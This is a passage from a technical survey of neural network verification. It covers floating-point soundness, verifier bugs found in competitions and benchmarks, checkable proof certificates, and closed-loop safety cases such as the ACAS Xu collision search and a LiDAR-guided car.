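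A finished profile would be a large improvement because two verifiers that encoded convolution differently could no longer both claim to follow the standard, and developers could prove their encodings correct. But the formal specifications come from documents "written for human consumption", and no proof shows that the two match, so a person has to judge whether the formula describes the operator that the network was trained with. Comparing a fast implementation with the reference on examples also only tests the implementation, even if the reference is trustworthy.

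*TorchLean* (2026) represents a network as a graph inside Lean, an interactive theorem prover, and uses the same graph for training, running and verifying the network. Training and verification both use Lean's definition of each operator, which rules out a mismatch between them. This helps only while the network stays inside the system. A team that exports the network to a car's processor still needs an argument that the exported version computes the same thing.

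### Real numbers and rounded ones

Computers can evaluate a layer's formula in different ways, even when everyone agrees on the formula. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels at which an engineer can describe a network, each adding to the one before.

| Level | What the description fixes | What it leaves open |
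|---|---|---|
| SL0 | the mathematical function | how the computer stores numbers |
| SL1 | the number format, and what happens when a result is too large for it | the order of the operations |
| SL2 | the order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials | how the compiler and processor carry them out |
| SL3 | the processor's registers and arithmetic units, and the rounding of each result | nothing that affects the output |

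Many verifiers reason at SL0, with exact real numbers. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of binary digits and round the rest away. In double precision, the neighbouring numbers above 2⁵³ are 2 apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 doesn't exist. A computer that rounds down and works from left to right therefore gets

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

With real numbers the answer is 1 in either order. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, has fewer digits, so the same discrepancy appears at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

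Few networks contain numbers that large, but rounding can break a property at ordinary values too. SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), is sometimes used in place of the logistic function because it takes less computation. In real arithmetic it never decreases as x increases, but Edoardo Manino and colleagues show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that it can in single precision. For x = 15 the result is 0.9375, and for x ≈ 15.000003 it is about 0.93749994. Adding 1 takes the second number past 16, where neighbouring floating-point numbers are twice as far apart, and the sum rounds up far enough to make the fraction smaller. A verifier that uses real numbers could therefore give a correct proof that SoftSign is monotone, even though the program that runs is not.

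The order of operations matters because a neuron may add up thousands of products, and ONNX doesn't specify an order. Cordeiro and colleagues list what determines it in practice. Processors working in parallel may combine partial sums in whatever order they finish them. Software chooses between several convolution algorithms according to the workload, and may merge neighbouring layers to save time. PyTorch and Keras let users fix the choice of algorithm, but the standard program for running ONNX files does not. Libraries also round functions such as exponentials differently.

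Cordeiro and colleagues cite accuracy differences of 2.9% between platforms that repeated the same training run, and of 6% for a whole image-recognition system. These figures overstate the problem for a network that has already been trained, because the first includes differences in training and the second includes camera noise. Rounding alone usually has a tiny effect, but it can change the classification of an input that lies very close to a decision boundary.

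Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such inputs exist for ordinary robust networks. They used MIPVerify, a verifier meant to be sound and complete, on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. For each of several PyTorch implementations of convolution, they found pictures for which MIPVerify had certified that no change within the permitted distance could alter the label, and changed versions within that distance that the implementation labelled differently. Rounding errors also differed between implementations, so testing one gave little information about another. MIPVerify itself computes in floating point, so these failures combine errors in the verifier's arithmetic with errors in the network's. A natural response is to make the verifier's arithmetic rigorous.

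### Theoretical and practical soundness

Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that rigorous arithmetic in the verifier is not enough. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds are correct for the network computed with exact real numbers, and practically sound if its bounds are correct for everything the deployed network can output. If r(x) is the set of outputs that the deployed network might give for input x, a practically sound proof of a property such as "the output is never negative" has to establish that

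for every x in the region and every z in r(x), z ≥ 0.

The set r(x) can have more than one member, because parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time.

Some verifiers account for rounding errors with interval arithmetic. At each step they round the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so that the exact result always lies between them. Szász and colleagues prove that the resulting interval also contains the deployed network's output if the deployment is deterministic and the verifier uses the same order of operations and number format. They also prove that if the deployment may use any order, then whatever the rounding rule, there are some inputs and some order of operations for which the verifier's interval misses an output that the deployed network can produce.

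The sum above demonstrates both results. A verifier that computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 never has to round, so it returns an interval containing only the number 1. A deployment that adds the 1 earlier outputs 0, which is outside the interval. If the verifier uses that order instead, 2⁵³ + 1 becomes the interval from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2, and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both possible outputs.

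A verifier could be safe for every order of addition if it knew which orders produced the smallest and largest outputs. Szász and colleagues show that the obvious candidates for the smallest, such as adding the numbers from largest to smallest, don't always produce it, and they suspect that finding the right order is NP-hard. More sophisticated bounds don't avoid the problem. For a plain sum, the method behind the CROWN family of verifiers, which includes the competition's recent winner, gives the same result as interval arithmetic. None of the ten verifier configurations that Szász and colleagues tested covered every deployment.

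The propositions show that bad cases exist but not how common they are, and the experiments used networks designed to expose the weakness. For a network from a trusted team, the risk is probably much smaller than the risk of a badly chosen region. The risk is larger when a company buys a network from a supplier it doesn't trust and relies on a verifier to approve it. Szász and colleagues acknowledge that they don't offer a practically sound verifier. They expect one would need strong assumptions about the deployment, because covering every possible environment would be impractical.

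### Leaving a margin

The easiest response is to prove slightly more than necessary. If a verifier proves that the mathematical network's output stays above ε throughout the region, and the deployed network never differs from it by more than ε there, then the deployed output is always positive. The braking network outputs at least 0.8 throughout its original region. Computing that output in single precision takes only a few roundings, each with an error below 10⁻⁷, so the car's software brakes too, whatever order it does the sums in. In the larger region that started at v = 0.1, the output falls to 0 at one corner, so there is no margin.

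Valot and colleagues, who work at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, develop this idea for aircraft certification. European guidance for machine learning in aircraft, which so far covers only the less critical kinds of failure, expects the deployed model to keep the properties that engineers verified in the trained one. Suppose that the requirement allows an error of at most R and the trained network's largest error is E. The deployed network may then differ from the trained one by up to

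ε = R − E.

If the trained network uses up the whole allowance, then ε = 0 and the deployed copy must match it exactly. Valot and colleagues derive similar formulas for average error and other common measures. They report that the deployed models in their industrial examples can meet the same requirements as the trained ones, even when they use less precise numbers.

However, they calculate E and the difference between the two networks on a dataset. This is appropriate for a claim about average performance on that dataset. A claim about every input in a region requires a proof that the difference never exceeds ε, and measuring the difference on samples leaves this as a judgement. A proof is possible in principle, but the worst-case bound grows with the number of operations, and in a deep network it may exceed the available margin even though the actual errors are tiny. Like other over-approximations,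 a margin makes some true properties impossible to prove.

### Fixing the deployment

A team can instead remove the variation by fixing the processor, the libraries, the compiler settings and the order of operations. Then r(x) has only one member, and Szász and colleagues' first result applies. Bound propagation that follows the same order and rounding rules is sound for that deployment.

This corresponds to SL3, and it requires attention to details that most machine learning engineers never see. Many processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, rounding once instead of twice. Whether a program uses that instruction depends on the optimising compiler. Some processors keep intermediate results at higher precision in their registers and round them only if the compiler has to move them to memory. According to Valot and colleagues, a C programmer can force the rounding by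 marking a variable as "volatile".

The team also loses some speed, because the software can no longer reorder sums or pick the fastest algorithm, and a new compiler or chip may invalidate the proof. In return, the team can calculate the effects of rounding instead of guessing them. It must still judge whether the compiler and the processor behave as documented. Makers of conventional safety-critical software already have to make that judgement, and they have much more experience with it than anyone has with neural networks.

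### Verifying the program itself

Software verifiers prove properties of ordinary programs and already model floating-point arithmetic. A team can convert its network to C, state the safety property as an assertion in the code and run a verifier on the result. If the same C file goes into the product, nobody has to trust the conversion from PyTorch or the meaning of ONNX, because the proof is about the C code. The verifier should find any conversion error that breaks the property, and other conversion errors don't matter for that property.

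The tools aren't good enough yet. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which contains 912 C programs ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The right verdict was known in advance for every program, and 462 contained a violation. On average, the tools gave the right verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. Roughly one in five of the verdicts they did give was therefore wrong, which is a far more serious defect than the low success rate. The tools also couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

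The first version of the benchmark led to large improvements in most of the tools between 2023 and 2024. The main annual competition for software verifiers has included the new version since its 2026 edition.

Even a perfect software verifier would need a description of what the program's libraries do. The exact results of C standard library functions such as exponentials and sines vary between implementations. Manino and colleagues checked 58 basic mathematical properties of these functions and found that 16 fail in single precision. The CORE-MATH library uses algorithms that other researchers have formally verified, which replaces trust in the library with a proof. But it has no square root function, and some of its functions use 128-bit arithmetic that most software verifiers don't support. When Manino and colleagues gave the verifiers explicit code for the library functions, the results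 hardly improved. A proof about C code also relies on the compiler to preserve the code's meaning.

### Using integers

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Whole numbers don't have this problem, and engineers often convert trained networks to 8-bit integers anyway, to save memory and power. Jia and Rinard recommend such quantised networks to eliminate floating-point issues. Szász and colleagues mention a related option, fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number has the same number of digits after the point and the rounding error has a known limit.

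For example, suppose the braking network receives d and v in hundredths, as whole numbers from 0 to 100, and computes ReLU(2v − d) − ReLU(d − 50). At 20 metres and 20 metres per second, d is 20, v is 50 and the output is exactly 80, whatever order the computer does the arithmetic in.

Integers can overflow. A signed 8-bit integer can't exceed 127. For a car at top speed, 2v is 200, which wraps round to −56 on a typical processor. With the obstacle 20 metres away, the first ReLU receives −76 and outputs 0, and the car doesn't brake. A verifier that assumed unlimited integers would still return UNSAT for this network. Real systems usually add up such products in 32 bits, which is enough here, but the mathematical model has to use the same width as the hardware.

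Quantisation also produces a new network, so a proof about the original doesn't carry over. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that mainstream verifiers such as α,β-CROWN represent numbers in a way that doesn't suit integers. Researchers instead use integer programming or solvers that work on individual bits. The network may lose accuracy when it is quantised, particularly below 8 bits. Some rounding also remains, because the sensor's reading of 20.4 metres has to become 20 or 21 before the network receives it. The conversion code in front of the network does this rounding, so an engineer can at least see it and include it in the specification.

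If a very small network uses integers, engineers can test it on every possible input instead of relying on the mathematical model. Manino and colleagues established the right answers for functions of one single-precision number by running all of the roughly four billion possible inputs. Two such numbers would give about 18 billion billion combinations, which is too many to run. The integer braking network has only 10,201 possible inputs, and an engineer could run them all on the car's own computer in well under a second.

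## Errors in verifiers and independently checked proofs

Most networks have too many possible inputs to test one by one, so engineers rely on verifiers, but verifiers contain bugs. Engineers can detect a false counterexample by running the network on it. A false UNSAT result, meaning that no counterexample exists, looks the same as a true one, and checking it could take as long as solving the problem again.

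### Checking a counterexample

Even a counterexample needs careful checking, because computers round numbers. Before 2026, the competition's organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that allowing this tolerance changes the problem. Suppose the braking network must brake whenever d ≤ 0.2 and v ≥ 0.1001. It meets this requirement, because 2v − d is then at least 0.0002. But with a tolerance of 0.001, a tool could submit d = 0.2 and v = 0.1, where the output is 0. The organisers would then have to accept both this counterexample and another tool's proof that none exists.

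In 2026 a counterexample's input had to lie exactly within the region, and the organisers computed the output with a fixed version of the standard ONNX software. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers didn't use that counterexample to penalise tools that had answered UNSAT. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since answers very close to a boundary still depend on the details of the reference software.

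### Penalties in the 2026 competition

The organisers recorded 1,135 incorrect results in the regular track, but these include SAT answers that came without a valid counterexample, so not all of them are false proofs.

Agate, an early prototype, received 955 of the penalties. On the benchmark about the remaining life of aircraft parts, it proved none of the 45 true properties and received 17 penalties, the same as the number of false properties, so it most likely answered SAT each time and failed to supply a usable counterexample. The other 180 penalties are harder to interpret. NeuralSAT and nnenum received 140 of them on safeNLP, the benchmark of user questions, and these could be false proofs or faulty counterexamples.

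The leading tools did much better. α,β-CROWN had one penalty and 3,164 correct answers, and five tools had no penalties. One of these five, Vibecheck, came second overall with 3,108 correct answers. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", which usually means an AI model wrote most of the code from people's instructions. If nobody has read the code closely, these results are most of the evidence for trusting the tool.

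Competition organisers generally detect a false UNSAT only when another tool finds a counterexample, so a verifier with no recorded errors may still be unsound. In 2023, Marabou returned UNSAT on every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no tool found a counterexample. Its results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

Something similar could happen again. In the 2026 vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT returned UNSAT on all 200 instances. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 123, so ACT's answer may be the only one for as many as 77 instances. Nobody found a counterexample to any of ACT's answers. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but the scoring would give it full marks even if some of those answers were wrong.

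### Networks with hidden counterexamples

Testing a verifier without relying on other verifiers requires knowing the right answer in advance. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) ensured this in *SoundnessBench* by training networks to contain counterexamples they had chosen.

For each network, they generated 20 random inputs with random labels. For ten of these, they picked a point near a corner of the permitted region, where every input value changes by at least 98% of the maximum. They then trained the network to give the wrong label by a small margin at the chosen points, and the right label at every other point an attack tested. These aims conflict because correcting the network at one point tends to break it at another, so the training reused the attack results from the previous 300 rounds.

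Verifiers usually run a quick attack before attempting a proof, and an easily found counterexample would end the test before any proof was attempted. Zhou and colleagues therefore discarded every planted counterexample that much stronger attacks could find. This left 206 in 26 small networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input.

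Any UNSAT answer on one of the 206 instances is a false proof. Three of the four verifiers gave some. All the failures came from three types of network:

| Verifier | Average pooling (20 instances) | Tanh (18 instances) | Vision transformer (20 instances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
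| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | not supported |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported |

The errors on average pooling came from auto_LiRPA, a library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use to compute bounds. An average pooling layer replaces a small square of the image with its average, then moves along by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeats. The library treated the stride as equal to the width of the square. When the two differed, it returned wrong bounds without warning. Comparing the two verifiers would have done little to reveal the mistake, because they shared it. The library's developers have since fixed it. Marabou's developers suspected that its errors came from its connection to Gurobi, a commercial solver, but the exact cause remains unknown.

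No verifier failed on the ordinary convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks. That is encouraging, but the benchmark can only expose bugs that its small networks trigger.

Keeping the answers secret is also difficult. Zhou and colleagues included ten ordinary inputs per network so that developers couldn't assume that every instance had a counterexample. The version in the 2025 competition lacked this protection, because every instance had a counterexample (SAT), as Kaulen and colleagues report. The 2026 version had 60 instances, and five tools each proved 14 of them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for another 45 and received its only penalty on the remaining one.

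### From a verdict to a proof

Proving a mature verifier correct is close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Researchers therefore check a proof certificate for each UNSAT answer instead.

Two constraints, x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 0, illustrate the basic step. The second is equivalent to −x ≥ 0, and adding this to the first gives 0 ≥ 1. This is false, so no x satisfies both constraints, and the proof doesn't require trying any values.

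With more constraints, each inequality may have to be multiplied by a weight, a number that is zero or positive, before they are added up. If the variables then cancel and leave a false statement, the constraints have no solution. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such weights, called a Farkas witness, exist for any finite set of linear constraints with no solution.

A ReLU network isn't linear, so the certificate also needs a tree. At each branching point the tree splits on one ReLU, with one branch for each side. A leaf is a place where the constraints already contradict each other, and it contains a Farkas witness for that contradiction. For the braking network in its original region, the constraints are d ≤ 0.2, v ≥ 0.5 and y ≤ 0, and three leaves are enough:

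| Leaf | Weighted constraints | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive, so 2v − d ≤ 0 | 2 × (v ≥ 0.5), 1 × (−d ≥ −0.2), 1 × (d − 2v ≥ 0) | 0 ≥ 0.8 |
| First active and second inactive, so y = 2v − d | the same, with d − 2v ≥ 0 now following from y ≤ 0 | 0 ≥ 0.8 |
| Both active, so d ≥ 0.5 | 1 × (d ≥ 0.5), 1 × (−d ≥ −0.2) | 0 ≥ 0.3 |

The checker confirms that every split has both its branches, then multiplies and adds. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the splits or found the weights. If a buggy verifier had given v ≥ 0.5 a weight of 1 in the first leaf, v would not cancel and the checker would reject the certificate. Bugs in the verifier's search then leave the user without a proof, which is much better than giving the user a false one.

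### Proof production in Marabou

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, built this into Marabou. They write a query's linear part as equations Ax = 0 with bounds l ≤ x ≤ u. The witness is a vector w for which

wᵀAx < 0 for every x within the bounds.

Since Ax = 0 would make the left side zero, no x can satisfy both the equations and the bounds. Marabou's linear solver already combines equations this way while it searches, so the verifier can extract the weights from that computation.

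The certificate also records lemmas, which are intermediate bounds that the verifier deduces. In the braking network, d ≤ 0.2 means that the second ReLU receives at most −0.3, so it outputs zero. If the certificate proves this at the root, the tree doesn't need to split on that ReLU.

On ACAS Xu, Isac and colleagues produced certificates in almost all cases, which added 5.7% to the running time on average. Checking a certificate was usually much faster than solving the original query. But ACAS Xu networks are small. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the size of the tree depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and that storing a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network. A better file format won't solve this completely, because the verification problem is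 NP-complete and most computer scientists would therefore not expect every true property to have a short certificate.

The original method for producing proofs is limited to ReLU and other piecewise-linear functions. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), proof production works with only some of Marabou's features.

Certificates may also make verifiers faster. The witness for the third leaf in the table doesn't use the split on the first ReLU, so it shows that the second ReLU can't be active anywhere in the region. A solver that detected this could skip the active case of the second ReLU in every other branch. Isac and colleagues suggested using proofs in this way, and *PICID* (2025) develops the idea.

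### A checker with its own proof

Marabou's first proof checker was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle make it accept a bad certificate. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a replacement called Imarabou, written in Imandra, an industrial system for writing programs, running them and proving theorems about them. Imarabou avoids rounding errors by calculating with exact numbers of any length.

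They proved two results about the checker's core. The first is that a valid witness means that a system of linear constraints has no solution. The second is that if that system has no solution, neither does the linear query it came from. They didn't prove the rest of the checker correct, including the part that checks that the splits cover every case, but they did prove some supporting results for it that could later form part of a full proof.

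Every input in the braking network's region falls under the second leaf, because the first ReLU is always active and the second is always inactive. A checker that accepted an unfinished tree without that leaf would have checked only impossible cases, even if all its arithmetic was correct.

Imarabou is more reliable than the C++ checker but doesn't scale as well. Desmartin and colleagues expected this trade-off and hope to reduce it with better data structures.

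### Certificates for bound propagation

The fastest verifiers rely mainly on bound propagation, while Marabou's certificates come from a linear solver. The two methods have much in common, because bounds from linear functions are also weighted sums of constraints. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes that each propagation step should produce its own certificate, made of exact fractions, and that these should combine into a proof of the whole result. The proof could then be checked without trusting the solver at all. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time to check one witness grows only linearly with the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. Each leaf is therefore quick to check, but a proof may have an enormous number of leaves.

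*TorchLean* implements bound propagation, including the linear bounds that CROWN uses, in the theorem prover Lean. Its checker goes through the network's graph and confirms that each layer's bounds in a certificate follow from those of earlier layers. For the braking network, the certificate would state that 2v − d lies between 0.8 and 2, and the checker would recompute this from the ranges of v and d.

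Verifiers that give only probabilistic guarantees need a different kind of certificate, because a sum of inequalities can't express "with high probability". *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* predicts that these certificates will require formal libraries of probability theory.

The 2026 competition did not require tools to supply certificates, but Ladner and colleagues name such a requirement as a long-term goal. Certificates would settle cases such as ACT's 200 UNSAT answers on the vision transformer benchmark without anyone having to find a counterexample.

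### What a checked certificate establishes

If the checker is correct, an accepted certificate shows that a particular set of constraints has no solution. It doesn't show that the constraints describe the network in the car or express what the engineer wanted. The colleague who divided distances by 200 metres instead of 100 could still obtain a valid certificate for d ≤ 0.1. A certificate based on exact real numbers also doesn't account for rounding in the deployed program.

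A parser produces the constraints by translating the network and the query into equations and bounds. If it misreads the stride of a pooling layer, the verifier can correctly prove a property of the wrong network, and a checker that uses the same constraints will accept the proof. A checker that built its own constraints from the network file would have had a good chance of catching the real pooling bug, but one that took them from the faulty library would not.

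Roy and colleagues say that the lack of a formal semantics in VNN-LIB 1.0 hindered work on certificates. ONNX still has no formal semantics, so nobody can yet prove that a parser has read a network file correctly.

Testing can catch some parser errors. An engineer can run the real network on many inputs in the region and check that its neuron values satisfy the equations and bounds, apart from the negated output condition. If a run violates them, the constraints exclude something the network can do. ACT includes a similar check, which compares sample runs with the tool's computed bounds.

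People also have to trust the checker's specification. Imarabou's theorems are about "queries" and "solutions" as its developers defined them in Imandra. If a definition were wrong, the theorems could still be proved, but they would guarantee the wrong thing. Someone has to judge whether the definitions are right, though they are far shorter than a verifier's code.

Finally, a bug in the prover, Imandra, could let it accept a false theorem, and a bug in the compiler could turn a correct checker into a faulty program. The risk is small for the central mathematics, because other researchers had already proved versions of Farkas' lemma in Isabelle, Coq and ACL2, but the step from the lemma to neural network queries has had much less scrutiny.

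## From a verified network to a safe system

A checked proof can establish that a network gives the right output for every input in a region. This is an open-loop property, which describes a single run of the network. But whether a vehicle crashes is a question of closed-loop safety, which depends on a series of outputs, each of which changes the next input. For example, a car that brakes is slower and closer to the obstacle a second later, so the network receives a different input and may give a different output.

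### One network, two outcomes

Suppose the car with the braking network approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. The car slows by 8 metres per second every second while braking and otherwise keeps its speed, and the network decides once a second whether to brake. At 20 metres per second, the network brakes at any distance below 75 metres. If the car starts just inside that limit, after one second of braking it is 59 metres away and moving at 12 metres per second, where y is −0.08 and the network releases the brake. It brakes again at 47 metres, releases at 39, rolls at 4 metres per second and finally stops about 18 metres from the obstacle.

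With the same network and the same proof, the car can hit the obstacle if the network runs only every three seconds. At exactly 75 metres y is zero, so the car doesn't brake, and it travels 60 metres before the network runs again. The network then brakes, as the verifier proved it would for a near obstacle and a fast car, but the car needs 25 metres to stop and has 15.

To prove anything about the whole loop, people need a model of it. If s is the state of the vehicle and its surroundings, P the sensor, C the network and f the vehicle's dynamics, then

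next state = f(s, C(P(s))).

A network verifier analyzes C. For a closed-loop proof, people must also supply P, f, a set of starting states and a set of states to avoid.

### The ACAS Xu collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that aircraft following the 45 ACAS Xu networks don't collide. They counted a collision when the two aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally and had no vertical separation. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. The ownship, which carries the system, flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200.

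All their assumptions favour the system. The sensors have no noise, the ownship obeys each command instantly and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. A collision under these conditions can't be blamed on a bad sensor or a slow pilot, but a proof of safety is weak because real sensors are noisy and real intruders turn.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last command, and whether the aircraft were converging vertically. For each group, their program calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It rounds those earlier states to a grid, runs the networks on them, and keeps only the states in which the networks would have given the command that led to the collision. It then repeats this for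 the second before. If no earlier states remain, that group of collisions can't happen. If the program gets back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a complete route from a normal start to a collision.

The method only runs the networks, so their size and type hardly matter, and nobody has to trust an encoding of their layers. But the result applies to a system that rounds the networks' inputs. When the search found a collision, Bak and Tran therefore replayed it in the original system without rounding. If the aircraft missed each other there, they rounded to a finer grid and searched again.

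The first attempt found collisions within about a minute, and they occurred in the original system too. Bak and Tran describe four in detail:

| Encounter | Ownship, feet per second | Intruder, feet per second | Duration | Final separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System turns as soon as the intruder is in range | 140 | 1,113 | 58 seconds | 309 feet |
| Intruder overtakes from behind | 114 | 1,100 | 61 seconds | 254 feet |
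| Fast ownship, aircraft converging vertically | 964 | 1,198 | 75 seconds | 498.5 feet |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | 159 seconds | under 500 feet |

The overtaking case is the most worrying. Given their starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if both had kept flying straight. Instead the system ordered a right turn that took the ownship back across the intruder's path. In the slow-intruder case, the command switched from weak left to strong right just as the intruder's direction passed from −π to π, where the input jumps but the actual direction does not. Bak and Tran think this probably caused the collision. The fast-ownship case counts as a collision by only 1.5 feet, so a slightly different definition would have excluded it.

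Random simulation finds few of these cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters when the aircraft were at the same height and 0.07 when they were converging vertically. In 150 million simulations of converging aircraft, no collision involved an ownship faster than 343 feet per second.

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran tried again with ownship speeds limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. On a finer grid, the search took 32 minutes and ruled out every collision. This proof covers a wide range of encounters, but it doesn't show that ACAS Xu is safe for all fast aircraft. It applies only to the system with rounding, and Bak and Tran warn that the original could still be unsafe. An operator could deploy the rounded system, usually with a small loss of performance. However, the proof also requires the ownship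 to fly at 1,000 feet per second or more, which is about 1,100 kilometres per hour. That is faster than an airliner cruises, and few unmanned aircraft fly at that speed.

The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying at each other at 1,200 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in less than half a second, so they could enter and leave it between checks. The search covers all starting positions, so it would usually catch the same encounter from a slightly different starting position, but this is not guaranteed. Bak and Tran say known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

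None of this refutes the open-loop properties that Katz and colleagues proved, but those properties were never sufficient for collision avoidance. Property 3, for example, applies only when the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more, and all four ownships in the table were slower throughout. The networks can therefore satisfy property 3 and still steer these aircraft into collisions.

### What the model of the loop takes as given

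The choices in a closed-loop model are easier to discuss than an epsilon because they have physical meanings, but people still have to make them. Bak and Tran's starting states exclude an intruder that the sensors first detect at 20,000 feet. They also assume that the intruder flies straight. No proof could cover every alternative because, as they point out, an intruder that is faster than the ownship and deliberately chases it can always cause a collision, so somebody has to decide which manoeuvres are reasonable to exclude.

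In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tested such a model against reality. They trained neural networks to steer a small racing car through hallways using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. They modelled the car's dynamics with standard equations for front steering and fitted the constants to their own car. They set the sideways slip to zero because most verification tools don't support the function needed to calculate it, and they saw little difference in the predictions. They modelled each beam by calculating the distance to the wall it would hit.

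The property was that a car starting within a 20-centimetre strip in the middle of the hallway would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take a turn. The tool, Verisig, proved this for seven of 12 controllers that used 21 beams. Ivanov and colleagues then tested all 12 in a real hallway of the same dimensions, ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with none covered. They counted a run as safe if the car didn't hit a wall.

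| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

One verified controller went from nine safe runs out of ten to none. A reflected beam doesn't return to the sensor, so the LiDAR data shows open space where there is a wall, and the sensor model didn't include this effect. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five beams around the corner in simulation, they got similar crashes. A follow-up, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), likewise attributes the accidents to noisy LiDAR data.

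Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the reflective surfaces are covered. Their results hardly support this, because the unverified controllers did just as well in that setting. Verisig ran out of time on four of these controllers and crashed on the fifth, so they may also be safe under the model. The results do support the more modest conclusion that the LiDAR model is fairly accurate without reflections. The model's accuracy matters more for safety than any difference between the controllers, and work on the network verifier would not have revealed it. The sensor model was also the slow part to verify, with the network taking only about 10% of the total verification time.

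### Deriving the specification from a proof about the vehicle

In the ACAS Xu work, people chose properties of the networks first and studied collisions later. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) instead starts with a proof about the physical system and calculates what the network must do for the proof to apply.

Differential dynamic logic is a language for proving properties of systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. In it, engineers describe a control envelope, which lists the actions a controller may take in each state without choosing between them. They prove that any controller that stays within the envelope keeps the system safe for an unlimited time. The proof includes an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves. A program then extracts a specification for the network C:

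for every state s in the invariant, the envelope permits the action C(s).

If a verifier proves this, the system the network controls is also safe indefinitely, even though the verifier checks only single runs of the network. The proof about the vehicle guarantees that a series of individually permitted actions never leads to a crash, which supplies the system lemma from the three-lemma decomposition.

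For the braking car, the envelope would let the brakes stay off only if the car could still stop in time at the next decision. At distance D and speed V, with T seconds between decisions, this means

D − VT ≥ V²/16.

At 20 metres per second, a network that decides every second must therefore brake at any distance below 45 metres, and one that decides every three seconds must brake below 85 metres. These calculated distances define "near", so nobody had to pick a round number for it. The braking network starts braking at 75 metres, so at this speed it passes with T = 1 and fails with T = 3, in line with the two outcomes above.

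Such requirements usually join many conditions with "and" and "or" and contain squares or products, which mainstream verifiers can't handle. Teuber and colleagues built a tool that divides the requirement into linear pieces, passes those to an ordinary verifier and checks any counterexample against the exact formula. For their aircraft example, a simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while their method produced about 19,000.

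In that example, networks advise an aircraft to climb or descend. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes these networks as a proof of concept inspired by early prototypes, so the results don't apply to equipment in service. Teuber and colleagues used an envelope that other researchers had already proved safe, and considered only intruders in level flight. Each previous advisory has its own network, and they checked eight. They proved safety for the two whose previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", and found collisions for the other six. In one case, a network's advice suddenly changed from climb to descend, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later.

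Following earlier work, Teuber and colleagues left the advisory "clear of conflict" out of the two proofs. The proofs therefore show that no other advisory from these two networks leads to a collision from a state in the invariant, but a network could still wrongly report that there is no danger. A less thorough check of intruders that were climbing or descending also found collisions for both networks.

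This approach is the best answer so far to where a network's specification should come from, at least when the network controls something with known physics. It doesn't remove the judgement, but moves it to the model of the vehicle, where engineers have more experience and can take measurements. In Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control example, the model assumes that the car in front drives at a constant speed, so the guarantee doesn't cover what happens if that car brakes, even though it has no time limit.

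### Assuming a model of the camera

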